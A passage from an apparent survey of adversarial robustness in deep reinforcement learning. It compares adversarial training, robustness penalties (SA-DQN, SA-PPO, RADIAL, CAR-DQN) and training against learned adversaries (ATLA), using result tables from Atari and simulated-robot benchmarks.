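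Even so, four seeds with equal training time are better evidence than the best of 15 runs. Pattanaik and colleagues criticise Mandlekar and colleagues for choosing the best run, and average over their own agents instead. Their results support the claim that retraining under attack can help when the physics changes. They don't report testing the retrained agents under attack, which Zhang and colleagues later examined.

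### PPO agents that failed to learn

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with 50% or 100% of steps under attack. The table compares these agents with ordinary PPO agents. "Lowest" is the lowest average reward under any of the five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary: natural | Ordinary: lowest | 50% attacked: natural | 50% attacked: lowest | 100% attacked: natural | 100% attacked: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
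| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −11.6 | −113 | −114.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 141 | 113 |

The adversarially trained agents did far worse than ordinary agents even when nobody attacked them. On Hopper, natural reward fell by 95% at an attack share of 50%. These agents had not learned the task, so their scores under attack are almost useless for judging robustness. The Humanoid agent trained at an attack share of 100% kept 80% of its natural reward under the strongest attack, while the ordinary agent kept 17%, but the first agent's natural reward was already very low.

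The training attack was the search for a low V(ŝ), which Zhang and colleagues concede is a poor match for the problem. A weak training attack would explain agents that perform well normally and fail under stronger attacks, but it doesn't easily explain agents that can't walk. This same attack left 99% of an ordinary trained Walker2d agent's reward intact, so it is odd that it should prevent another agent from learning anything.

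One possibility is that agents are more vulnerable while they are still learning. Another is that the attack disrupted the learning updates more than the robot's behaviour, either by distorting the value estimates or by causing the probability ratio to be computed on the wrong observation. Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives the algorithm for PPO with a robustness penalty but not for the adversarially trained baseline, so it doesn't show which observations the baseline's ratio and value network used. Training PPO with random noise of the same size would help show whether the choice of attack was responsible, which would be unlikely if those agents also failed.

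The training schedule may also matter. Zhang and colleagues raised the budget gradually over the first three-quarters of training for the agents with a robustness penalty, but they describe no such schedule for the adversarially trained agents. Mandlekar and colleagues needed a gradual schedule with TRPO, and Pattanaik and colleagues started from agents that could already perform the task. Zhang and colleagues cite both papers for their PPO baseline, but the baseline differs from each in algorithm and attack, and possibly in schedule.

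PPO is also sensitive to its settings. Ordinary PPO reached only about 2,000 on Humanoid with settings from earlier work, and Zhang and colleagues raised this to about 5,000 by changing the learning rates. They report no similar search for adversarial training. They describe repeated runs, at least 15 of each, only for ordinary PPO and PPO with a penalty. A single unlucky run could explain one bad score but is unlikely to explain failure on all three robots at both attack shares. Something in this version of adversarial training consistently went wrong, and a different version of PPO training might avoid it.

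### DDPG under five attacks

The DDPG agents are a better test because most of them learned their tasks. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents and reported the agent with the median reward under its strongest attack.

Their main results table contains an error, however. For agents trained with half their steps under attack, it lists the same natural rewards and standard deviations as for ordinary DDPG in all five tasks. The appendix gives different values for every task except Inverted Pendulum, where both agents score the maximum of 1,000. The main table almost certainly repeats the wrong row, so the table below uses the appendix values.

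| Task | Ordinary: natural | Ordinary: lowest | 50% attacked: natural | 50% attacked: lowest | 100% attacked: natural | 100% attacked: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 1,522 | 31 | 1,082 | −52 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 2,694 | 41 | 973 | 24 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 39 | 1,000 | 82 |
| Reacher | −4.37 | −27.87 | −5.20 | −25.81 | −5.71 | −27.44 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 1,818 | 837 | 462 | 302 |

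The correction matters most on Hopper, where training with half the steps attacked reduced natural reward by 18%. On the other tasks the reduction was small or absent. This is very different from PPO, and is consistent with DDPG's critic being able to learn from actions that the policy would not have chosen on the true readings. But the two sets of agents also trained against different attacks, so the algorithm may not be the only reason for the difference.

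At an attack share of 50%, the lowest attack reward improved slightly on Reacher and Walker2d and fell on the other three tasks. The 47-point gain on Walker2d could easily have arisen by chance, since the scores had standard deviations of 985 and 722 across 50 episodes each. Reacher's gain of about 2 points is somewhat firmer, but it is still smaller than the usual variation between episodes. The losses on Hopper and Inverted Pendulum are much clearer.

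On Hopper, the agent did worse under all five attacks. Under the critic attack, its reward fell from 2,504 to 1,789. The baseline's citation to Pattanaik and colleagues suggests that it trained against this attack. If so, unfamiliar attacks do not fully explain its poor results. Under the critic attack, reward rose slightly on Ant (by 35 points), Reacher (by 0.5) and Walker2d (by 90).

Scores under the critic attack should be compared cautiously because the attack uses each agent's own critic. On Inverted Pendulum, it did not lower the ordinary agent's reward but reduced those of the adversarially trained agents to 703 and 174. Their critics had probably been trained on more falling poles and so gave the attack better directions. The MAD attack, which uses no critic, also reduced their rewards from 1,000 to 238 and 121, so the policies themselves had become easier to disrupt.

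Attacking every training step caused further damage. On Hopper, the agent trained this way scored 973 without an attack, with a standard deviation of zero. The task gives about one point for each step that the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so this score is consistent with a robot that has learned to stand almost still. On Walker2d, the agent scored 462 without an attack but 809 under the critic attack. It never had to act on accurate readings during training, so it may have become used to inaccurate ones.

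### Why both sets of results can be right

The favourable studies changed the robot's physics, and Zhang and colleagues changed its observations. Xu and colleagues treat these as separate problems in their survey. For changed physics, the worst case is over the transition probabilities P in some set F instead of over the observations:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in F} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

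Here the agent always sees its true state. If a heavier leg makes the robot lean too far, its sensors show the lean and the agent can correct it. Under an observation attack, the sensors may show a lean that doesn't exist, and the agent makes a mistake by correcting for it.

One kind of robustness can work against the other. Suppose a controller has to move a cart to a target. At each step, it reads the distance to the target and moves the cart by k times that distance. With k = 1 and accurate readings, the cart arrives in one step. If the motor loses half its power, each step halves the remaining distance. A more forceful controller with k = 1.5 does better with the weak motor because each step leaves a quarter of the distance.

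Suppose the motor is back at full strength, but an attacker can falsify the reading by up to 1 cm. With k = 1, the cart ends every step within 1 cm of the target. With k = 1.5, an attacker who alternates the sign of the error can build up a swing of 3 cm to either side. The more forceful controller, k = 1.5, is therefore less robust to false readings, even though it is more robust to a weak motor.

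Adversarial training could change a robot's behavior in the same way. An agent that often has to recover from bad actions may learn to correct its position quickly and strongly, which helps when its body is heavier than usual but could make it more vulnerable to false readings. Mandlekar and colleagues measured increased force on Hopper, which would be consistent with this but doesn't prove anything about the other agents.

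Robustness to changed physics doesn't require perturbed observations at all. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained soft actor-critic agents whose chosen action a was mixed with an adversary's action ā:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

Reward in the training environment fell sharply on some tasks, including Hopper and Half-Cheetah, with α = 0.2, but stayed close to normal with α = 0.01. Agents trained with the stronger adversary (α = 0.2) still kept more of their reward in most tests that changed physical parameters such as mass. Reward was compared with each agent's own score at normal mass, so an agent that started lower could look more robust without scoring higher. Liu and colleagues respond to the trade-off between training reward and robustness by adjusting α during training instead of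 fixing it in advance.

The two sets of DDPG results overlap most directly on Hopper. Pattanaik and colleagues' retrained agents coped better with changed physics, while Zhang and colleagues' agent did worse under every attack. The agents were not equivalent, because their training differed in starting point and budget, and neither group ran the other's tests. Running the five attacks on Pattanaik and colleagues' agents, and changing the robot's mass for Zhang and colleagues' agents, would show whether the same training can help with one problem while making the other worse.

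## Penalising changed decisions in the loss

Training on perturbed rollouts left PPO agents unable to walk and gave most DQN and DDPG agents little protection. Zhang and colleagues proposed collecting rollouts without attacks and adding a robustness penalty to the training loss instead. The penalty is large if a permitted perturbation would change the agent's decision. They call the resulting algorithms SA-DQN, SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, where SA stands for state-adversarial.

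One update of SA-DQN goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of unperturbed transitions from replay memory.
2. It computes the usual targets from the true next observations.
3. For each observation s in the batch, it notes the preferred action a* and searches B(s), the set of permitted substitutes, for the ŝ at which a* does worst against its rivals.
4. It takes a gradient step on the temporal-difference loss plus κ times the penalty, where κ is a small weight such as 0.01.

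Penalising changed decisions in the loss avoids three problems with perturbed rollouts. The targets come from unperturbed frames, so an attack can't bias them. The program computes each perturbation from the current weights, whereas a perturbation in replay memory may be hundreds of thousands of steps old. The agent also plays without being attacked, so it still sees the long rallies it needs to learn from.

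The disadvantage is that the agent never experiences the results of an attack. If a wrong move would leave the paddle in a corner that the agent normally avoids, replay memory will hold few frames from that corner, and the penalty will do little to make the agent's decisions there robust.

### The bound behind the penalty

The penalty rests on a theorem that limits how much reward the worst attacker can take away. It measures the change in the agent's behaviour by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two policies never choose the same action. For a policy π with value V without an attack and Ṽ under the strongest attacker, Zhang and colleagues prove that

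$$\max_{s}\big\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big\} \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|$$

The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, one that acts on ŝ. It then applies an earlier result on how far the returns of two policies can differ.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 in discounted return. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can't move the action probabilities by more than about 0.01 in any state. For DQN, which always takes its top action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so a single vulnerable state makes the bound uninformative. The theorem gives a reason to keep decisions stable, but it doesn't predict how much reward a real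 agent will lose.

The bound also limits only how much reward an attack can take away, not how much the policy earns. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, the policy that acts at random has a distance of 0, so an attack can't reduce its value. But that value is only 50, compared with 100 for the ordinary optimal policy when there is no attack. Training therefore has to balance the penalty against the ordinary training loss instead of replacing that loss.

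### Penalties for DQN, PPO and DDPG

The bound takes the maximum over every state, which no program can compute for Atari. The penalties instead add up the worst case for each observation in the training data, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained agent.

For DQN, a distance that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a hinge on the Q-value margin:

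$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

where c is a small positive constant. In the earlier Pong example, an attack with a budget of 1/255 puts "up" ahead of "down" by 0.0035. The penalty for that frame is 0.0035, and a gradient step raises the Q-value of "down" and lowers that of "up" on the perturbed frame. Once "down" leads by at least c under the worst perturbation found, the term stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

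The penalty again uses the preferred action a* in place of a correct label, so if the agent prefers a bad move, the penalty makes that mistake harder to change. This is a reason to begin training without the penalty, as SA-DQN and SA-DDPG both do. SA-DDPG leaves it out for the first half of its 2 million steps.

For PPO, the derivation goes through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half that divergence. For the Gaussian policies described earlier, this divergence is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises, so the penalty is

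$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 at one joint, a perturbation that moves the mean by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.5. The total variation distance is then at most 0.5, and its actual value is about 0.38.

DDPG outputs a single action, so even a tiny change would count as a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues imagine adding Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the size of the change. The penalty becomes the sum over the batch of

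$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\rVert_2$$

times a constant. The agent doesn't need the noise during training.

### Finding the worst perturbation

All three penalties contain a maximum over B(s), which a program can approximate from below or from above. A gradient search gives a lower bound, because it may miss the worst perturbation. SA-DQN uses PGD for this search, while SA-PPO and SA-DDPG use the same noisy gradient steps as the MAD attack.

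Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. It replaces the network's nonlinear steps with simpler constraints that allow every output the real network could produce and some that it couldn't. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit could take. It starts with the range of each pixel, works out the ranges in the first layer, and continues through the network until it has a range for every Q-value. Minimising the resulting upper bound also limits the true maximum, which can't exceed it.

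Intervals can be too pessimistic. Suppose an attacker can move a single input x between 0.4 and 0.6, and the Q-values are x + 0.1 for "down" and x for "up". The value of "down" is always 0.1 higher, but its interval is 0.5 to 0.7 and the interval for "up" is 0.4 to 0.6. The intervals overlap because the method does not account for both values depending on the same x. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a tighter method that also works backwards through the network and takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass.

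If the upper bounds show that no other action can rank above a* anywhere in B(s), then a* is certified, meaning that no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can change the decision. An uncertified action may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose, as in the example with x.

Certifying individual actions does not always guarantee the total reward. When every action in an episode is certified, the attacker can't change any of them and the reward is guaranteed, but only for that starting position. If 20 steps are uncertified and each allows two actions, there are more than a million possible courses of play to check. For robots, the bounds limit how far the action can move, and bounding the reward would also require bounds on the physics.

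### Results for SA-DQN

The table gives the scores Zhang and colleagues report at a budget of 1/255, with 10-step PGD as the attack. The last column is the share of actions certified when training used convex relaxation.

| Game | PGD: natural | PGD: attack | Relaxation: natural | Relaxation: attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
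| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The adversarially trained agents in the same study had almost no protection against this attack. The version with PGD lost 40% of its reward on RoadRunner and 30% on Freeway. The version with convex relaxation lost almost nothing, and a 50-step attack did no further damage. Without an attack, the relaxation agents scored 30 on Freeway, compared with 34 for undefended DQN.

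None of the PGD agents' actions could be certified, even on Pong, where the agent won every point under attack. Training with PGD does not penalise loose bounds, so a certification rate of zero is weak evidence that an agent is vulnerable.

RoadRunner shows the opposite problem, because the relaxation agent kept its full score while fewer than half of its actions were certified. Oikarinen and colleagues tested what could happen on the uncertified steps with a greedy worst-case reward, which assumes that the attacker can force any action the bounds don't rule out and picks the one with the lowest estimated value at each step. The SA-DQN agent scored 44,300 on RoadRunner under PGD but 0 under this test. Part of the gap must come from loose bounds, but a stronger attack than PGD might also force some of these low-value actions.

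### Results for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG

For robots, the table gives natural reward and the lowest reward under the five attacks described earlier. The top three rows show PPO agents and the rest show DDPG agents.

| Task | Undefended: lowest | Gradient search: natural | Gradient search: lowest | Relaxation: natural | Relaxation: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
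| Walker2d (PPO) | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |
| Ant (DDPG) | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper (DDPG) | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Inverted Pendulum (DDPG) | 92 | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher (DDPG) | −27.87 | −5.38 | −12.10 | −5.24 | −12.44 |
| Walker2d (DDPG) | 790 | 3,318 | 1,210 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

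Both versions of the penalty raised the lowest reward on every task. The largest gain was on Humanoid, where the agent trained with gradient search lost 8% of its reward under the strongest attack, while the undefended agent lost 83%. Without an attack, the agent trained with gradient search also earned more reward than ordinary PPO, 6,624 compared with 5,271. Zhang and colleagues saw the same improvement on Humanoid across at least 15 training runs. A penalty on sudden changes may help learning in general on a robot with so many sensor readings.

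Convex relaxation was clearly better on Atari, but gradient search did better on six of these eight tasks. Controlling the worst case more tightly evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score, perhaps because a pessimistic bound also penalises harmless changes in a robot's movement.

The choice of test attack matters because SA-PPO's penalty directly targets the MAD attack. On Walker2d, SA-PPO with gradient search kept 97% of its natural reward under MAD but only 53% under RS, the attack that trains its own critic. On Hopper, it kept 85% under MAD and 40% under RS. Testing with MAD alone would have made these agents look much safer than they were.

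### A separate student network

A year before SA-DQN, Fischer, Mirman and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found another way to keep perturbations out of the targets. Their system, RS-DQN, has two networks. The Q-network learns from unperturbed transitions with the ordinary DQN loss. The student network S plays the game, and it learns to copy the Q-network's preferred action even when its own input is perturbed:

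$$L = -\log \pi_S\big(\arg\max_a Q(s,a)\,\big|\,\hat s\big)$$

Here π_S is the softmax of the student's outputs, and PGD computes ŝ against the student. This turns the defence into an image classification problem, with the Q-network supplying the labels. Because the student doesn't estimate returns, making it robust can't directly damage the Q-values. Robust training can still affect them indirectly, since the student's actions determine which experience enters replay memory.

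Fischer and colleagues trained one kind of student on PGD perturbations and another on interval bounds. They tested the first with 4-step PGD at a budget of 0.004. For the second, they measured the largest budget at which each action was certified. The last column gives the average of these budgets in brightness steps.

| Game | DQN: natural | DQN: attack | PGD student: natural | PGD student: attack | Interval student: natural | Certified budget |
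|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 3.3 | 113 | 121 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

The students kept most of their reward under attack on every game, which no adversarially trained DQN had done at the time. Certification reduced performance more, and the Pong agent lost about three-quarters of its winning margin. Fischer and colleagues describe the interval students as certifiably robust to changes of one brightness step, but an average above 1 does not rule out individual frames below 1.

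Later papers report that their own methods outperform RS-DQN, but the comparison is unfair for two reasons. Fischer and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored only 222 on BankHeist and 9,407 on RoadRunner, while the undefended agents in later studies scored about 1,300 and 43,000, so the difference in attack reward partly reflects weaker training. Zhang and colleagues also quote scores for students trained on frames perturbed by an additional attack. On RoadRunner, that student's attack reward was 5,753, compared with 9,293 for the student in the table.

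### Penalising only the mistakes that matter

SA-DQN treats every change of decision alike. If "down" is worth 0.70 and "stay" 0.66, it discourages a switch between them as strongly as it would if "stay" were worth −0.80. Oikarinen and colleagues address this with RADIAL, whose loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss computed from interval bounds.

For PPO, the adversarial loss is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any permitted perturbation. The program computes it using the lowest probability the bounds allow for an action that turned out better than expected, and the highest for one that turned out worse. Training then raises the lower bound on the probability of good actions and reduces the upper bound for bad ones.

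For DQN, Oikarinen and colleagues got better results by penalising overlap between the intervals. For the action a in the stored transition, the loss is

$$\sum_{y} D(y)\,\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D(y)\big),\qquad D(y)=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

with bars above and below for the upper and lower bounds. Suppose the bounds extend 0.5 to either side of each Q-value, and the three actions are worth 0.70 ("down"), 0.66 ("stay") and −0.80 ("up"). "Stay" overlaps with "down" far more than "up" does, but it contributes only about 0.04 to the loss, while "up" contributes about 0.38. Training therefore concentrates on separating "down" from the action that would lose the point.

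Oikarinen and colleagues retested SA-DQN with convex relaxation alongside their own agents. Both methods were trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, so the tests at larger budgets show how well the protection holds against perturbations stronger than those used in training.

| Game | SA-DQN: 1/255 | SA-DQN: 3/255 | SA-DQN: 5/255 | RADIAL: 1/255 | RADIAL: 3/255 | RADIAL: 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
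| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

On Pong, 100% of SA-DQN's actions were certified at a perturbation budget of 1/255, compared with 89% of RADIAL's. But a certificate applies only to its own budget, and at 5/255 SA-DQN's performance collapsed while RADIAL won every point.

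The PGD test isn't designed to make the agent take harmful actions, and RADIAL scored slightly higher on Freeway with the attack than without it. Oikarinen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks on agents need to improve.

RADIAL also did well on robots, scoring 4,475 on Walker2d under the MAD attack at a budget of 0.075, against 3,264 for SA-PPO. On Half-Cheetah, however, undefended PPO scored 5,566 without an attack and 5,179 under MAD at the same budget, ahead of both RADIAL (4,724 and 4,480) and SA-PPO (4,175 and 4,179). The penalties helped there only when the budget doubled to 0.15 and undefended PPO fell to 1,484. This comparison used only MAD, so it does not show how RADIAL would do against RS.

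### Estimating the worst case directly

RADIAL agents attacked with a perturbation budget of 1/255 earned nearly as much on all four Atari games as undefended agents earn without an attack. Scores at that budget therefore no longer distinguish between good methods, and the SA-DQN figures are now mainly of historical interest. Agents trained with Wu and Vorobeychik's bootstrapped curriculum later withstood much larger budgets. Newer work has mostly tried to improve the objective itself.

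A penalty on changed decisions only indirectly concerns reward. For a fixed policy, however, the value under the strongest attacker obeys a Bellman equation of its own, which Zhang and colleagues prove:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

WocaR-RL, the method in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates this worst-case value during training and combines it with the ordinary target. The agent can then account for the harm an attack would do several steps later, which neither the SA penalties nor RADIAL's overlap term measures. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit it with training more efficiently than earlier methods.

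Li and colleagues question whether robustness has to reduce natural reward. Zhang and colleagues had proved that some environments have no policy that is best in every state under attack, but in their three-state example the attacker may replace any state with any other. Li and colleagues argue that a small change to the pixels almost never changes which action is truly best. If it never does, an agent with perfectly accurate Q-values loses no reward under attack, and the policy that is optimal without an attack is also the most robust.

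On this account, real agents fail because their Q-values are accurate only on average. For example, if the possible observations form a line from 0 to 1, with a faulty patch 0.0001 wide in every stretch of 0.01, the network errs on only 1% of observations and plays well without an attack. But an attacker with a budget of 0.005 can reach a faulty patch from anywhere. If no Q-value is off by more than δ, the attacker can only make the agent choose an action whose true value at ŝ is within 2δ of the best.

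This suggests minimising the largest error instead of the average one. No program can check every observation, so their agent, CAR-DQN, minimises a substitute for the largest error. The underlying theory uses the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{\hat s'\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\big)$$

which is the target suggested earlier for perturbed next frames, but with the worst permitted perturbation.

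Li and colleagues report top-tier results for CAR-DQN. Their 2025 extension, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, adapts the method to PPO for simulated robots and reports improved natural and robust performance both there and on Atari games. The theory is more convincing for Atari, because it assumes a finite set of actions, which robots don't have, and because the perturbations allowed on robots can be large. On Reacher, an attacker who can move each reading by 1.5 standard deviations may well produce readings for which a different movement would be right.

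### What the penalties cost

The extra computation is considerable. Zhang and colleagues found that SA-DQN takes 40 hours to train with PGD and about 10 hours more with convex relaxation. RADIAL needs less computation because it uses plain interval bounds, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided as too loose and unstable. Oikarinen and colleagues measured 17 hours in total for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

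A developer also has to choose the weight of the penalty, when to introduce it and how quickly to raise the budget. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN had to update its target network every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000. The penalty covers only perturbations in B(s), so it doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary image changes, such as changes in brightness or contrast.

A less visible drawback, which Ezgi Korkmaz found, is that agents trained in this way misestimate the Q-values of non-optimal actions. The hinge penalty is a plausible cause. In the Pong example, "down" is worth 0.70 and "up" 0.68, and an attack can shift the margin by 0.0235. With this shift and c = 0.01, the penalty keeps affecting training until "down" leads by 0.0335 on the true frame. The network can respond by becoming less sensitive to the pixels, as intended, or by lowering its estimate for "up" to 0.6665, which is wrong.

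An agent that always takes its top action can play well despite such errors, and DQN's target uses only the highest Q-value. The errors matter when someone needs to know how much worse an alternative would be, for instance when the preferred action is unavailable. They can also distort a robustness test, since an attack that targets the action with the lowest Q-value may pick the wrong one and make the agent look safer than it is. RS-DQN avoids part of the problem by applying its defence only to the student, so the Q-network is trained without any penalty.

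## Training against a learned adversary

A robustness penalty keeps an agent's decisions stable one observation at a time, but it doesn't account for what an attacker could gain by planning ahead. The other main improvement on perturbed-rollout training uses a learned adversary, which is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's total reward. The agent and the adversary train against each other.

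### Attacks that plan ahead

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork where its Q-values are 10 for a narrow bridge and 6 for a detour, so it prefers the bridge. The value of 10 is correct only if nobody attacks the robot on the bridge. An attack that aims for the action with the lowest Q-value uses false readings to send the robot on the detour. False readings can do no further harm there, so the robot earns a return of 6. Another attacker could leave the readings alone at the fork, wait until the robot is on the bridge, and then make it step off the edge for a return of 0.

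Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use the term "myopic" for attacks that consider only the current step. They prove that in some environments the common myopic attacks fail to find the strongest attack.

### The attacker's decision problem

If the agent's weights are fixed, finding the strongest attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues proved this in their 2020 paper by treating the agent as part of the environment. At each step the attacker observes the true state s, its action is to choose the observation ŝ that the agent will see, and its reward is −r, the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The probability of each next state is

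$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here the agent's policy π is only one of the rules that determine what happens next. Standard results then guarantee that a strongest attacker exists and can be deterministic.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this result into an attack. The adversary is a neural network that takes the true state s and outputs a change Δ to the readings. The agent sees s + Δ, clipped to the perturbation budget. PPO trains the adversary on the agent's rewards with the sign reversed. The attack needs no gradients from the agent, so it also works on an agent whose weights are secret.

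They call the attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because a trained network only approximates the strongest attacker. To make the approximation closer, they trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the most damaging one. On Ant, the RS attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward from 5,687 to 268, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872. On Half-Cheetah, the RS attack reduced the reward to 489 and the learned adversary reduced it to −660. The learned adversary produced negative rewards by making the robots move backwards.

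A more stable neural network would not remove every weakness of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also solved a small grid world exactly, using a table instead of a network, so the agent's policy contained no approximation errors. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell still made the agent run into a trap repeatedly.

### Alternating training with learned adversaries

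Zhang and colleagues then used the adversary for training, in a method they call ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). One round goes like this:

1. The program freezes the agent and lets the adversary perturb its observations during a batch of rollouts. It records (s, Δ, −r, s′) at each step.
2. PPO updates the adversary on this batch.
3. The program freezes the adversary and collects new rollouts, again under attack. This time it records what the agent saw, (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′).
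4. PPO updates the agent, and the next round begins.

The agent and the adversary each get one update per round, so the adversary never finishes learning against any one version of the agent. In ATLA, the agent still trains on perturbed rollouts, with every step under attack, but the adversary improves along with it and is trained to lower the reward of the whole episode.

The agent performed worse when its policy and advantage estimates were trained on the true state s instead of the perturbed observation recorded in step 3. This fits the earlier argument that PPO should compute its probability ratio on the observation the agent acted on.

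### Why memory can help

The agent's task is harder than the adversary's because only the adversary sees the true state. Several true states may produce the same observation ŝ. Even against a fixed adversary, the agent therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

If the adversary can adapt to the agent, there may be no best policy at all among those without memory. Zhang and colleagues prove this with the three-state environment mentioned earlier. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next state in a circle. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and otherwise nothing. (The list of transitions in their appendix contains errors, but the values they calculate fit this version.) The attacker can show the agent any of the three states. With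 γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimal policy, strongest attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice, strongest attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, strongest attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, strongest attack | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

A best policy would have to match or beat every other policy from every starting state. To match "always stay", it has to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so it must never leave either. But the attacker can show state 1 while the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent must also stay whenever it sees state 1. It then never leaves state 1 and earns 0 from there, which is worse than the 50 earned by choosing at random.

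The theorem only rules out a policy that is best from every starting state. A developer can still rank the policies by their average over the three starting states, where "always stay" averages about 67 and random choice averages 50.

An agent that remembers its last reward can do much better. Suppose it stays where it is on the first step. After that, it stays if the last step earned 1 and moves on if it earned nothing. Starting from state 2 or 3, it stays forever, for a return of 100. Starting from state 1, it earns nothing on the first step, moves on, and then stays in state 2, for a return of 99. The attacker can't affect this agent, because it ignores the observations and relies on rewards, which remain accurate.

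ATLA's agents remember past observations and actions instead of rewards. They could still notice, for example, that a reading has jumped further than the last action could have moved the robot. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. Such exact methods are too slow for simulated robots, so for those they used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next.

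### What ATLA achieved

The table gives natural reward followed by the lowest reward under six attacks, including the learned adversary. The budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
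| Perturbed rollouts, critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Ordinary PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
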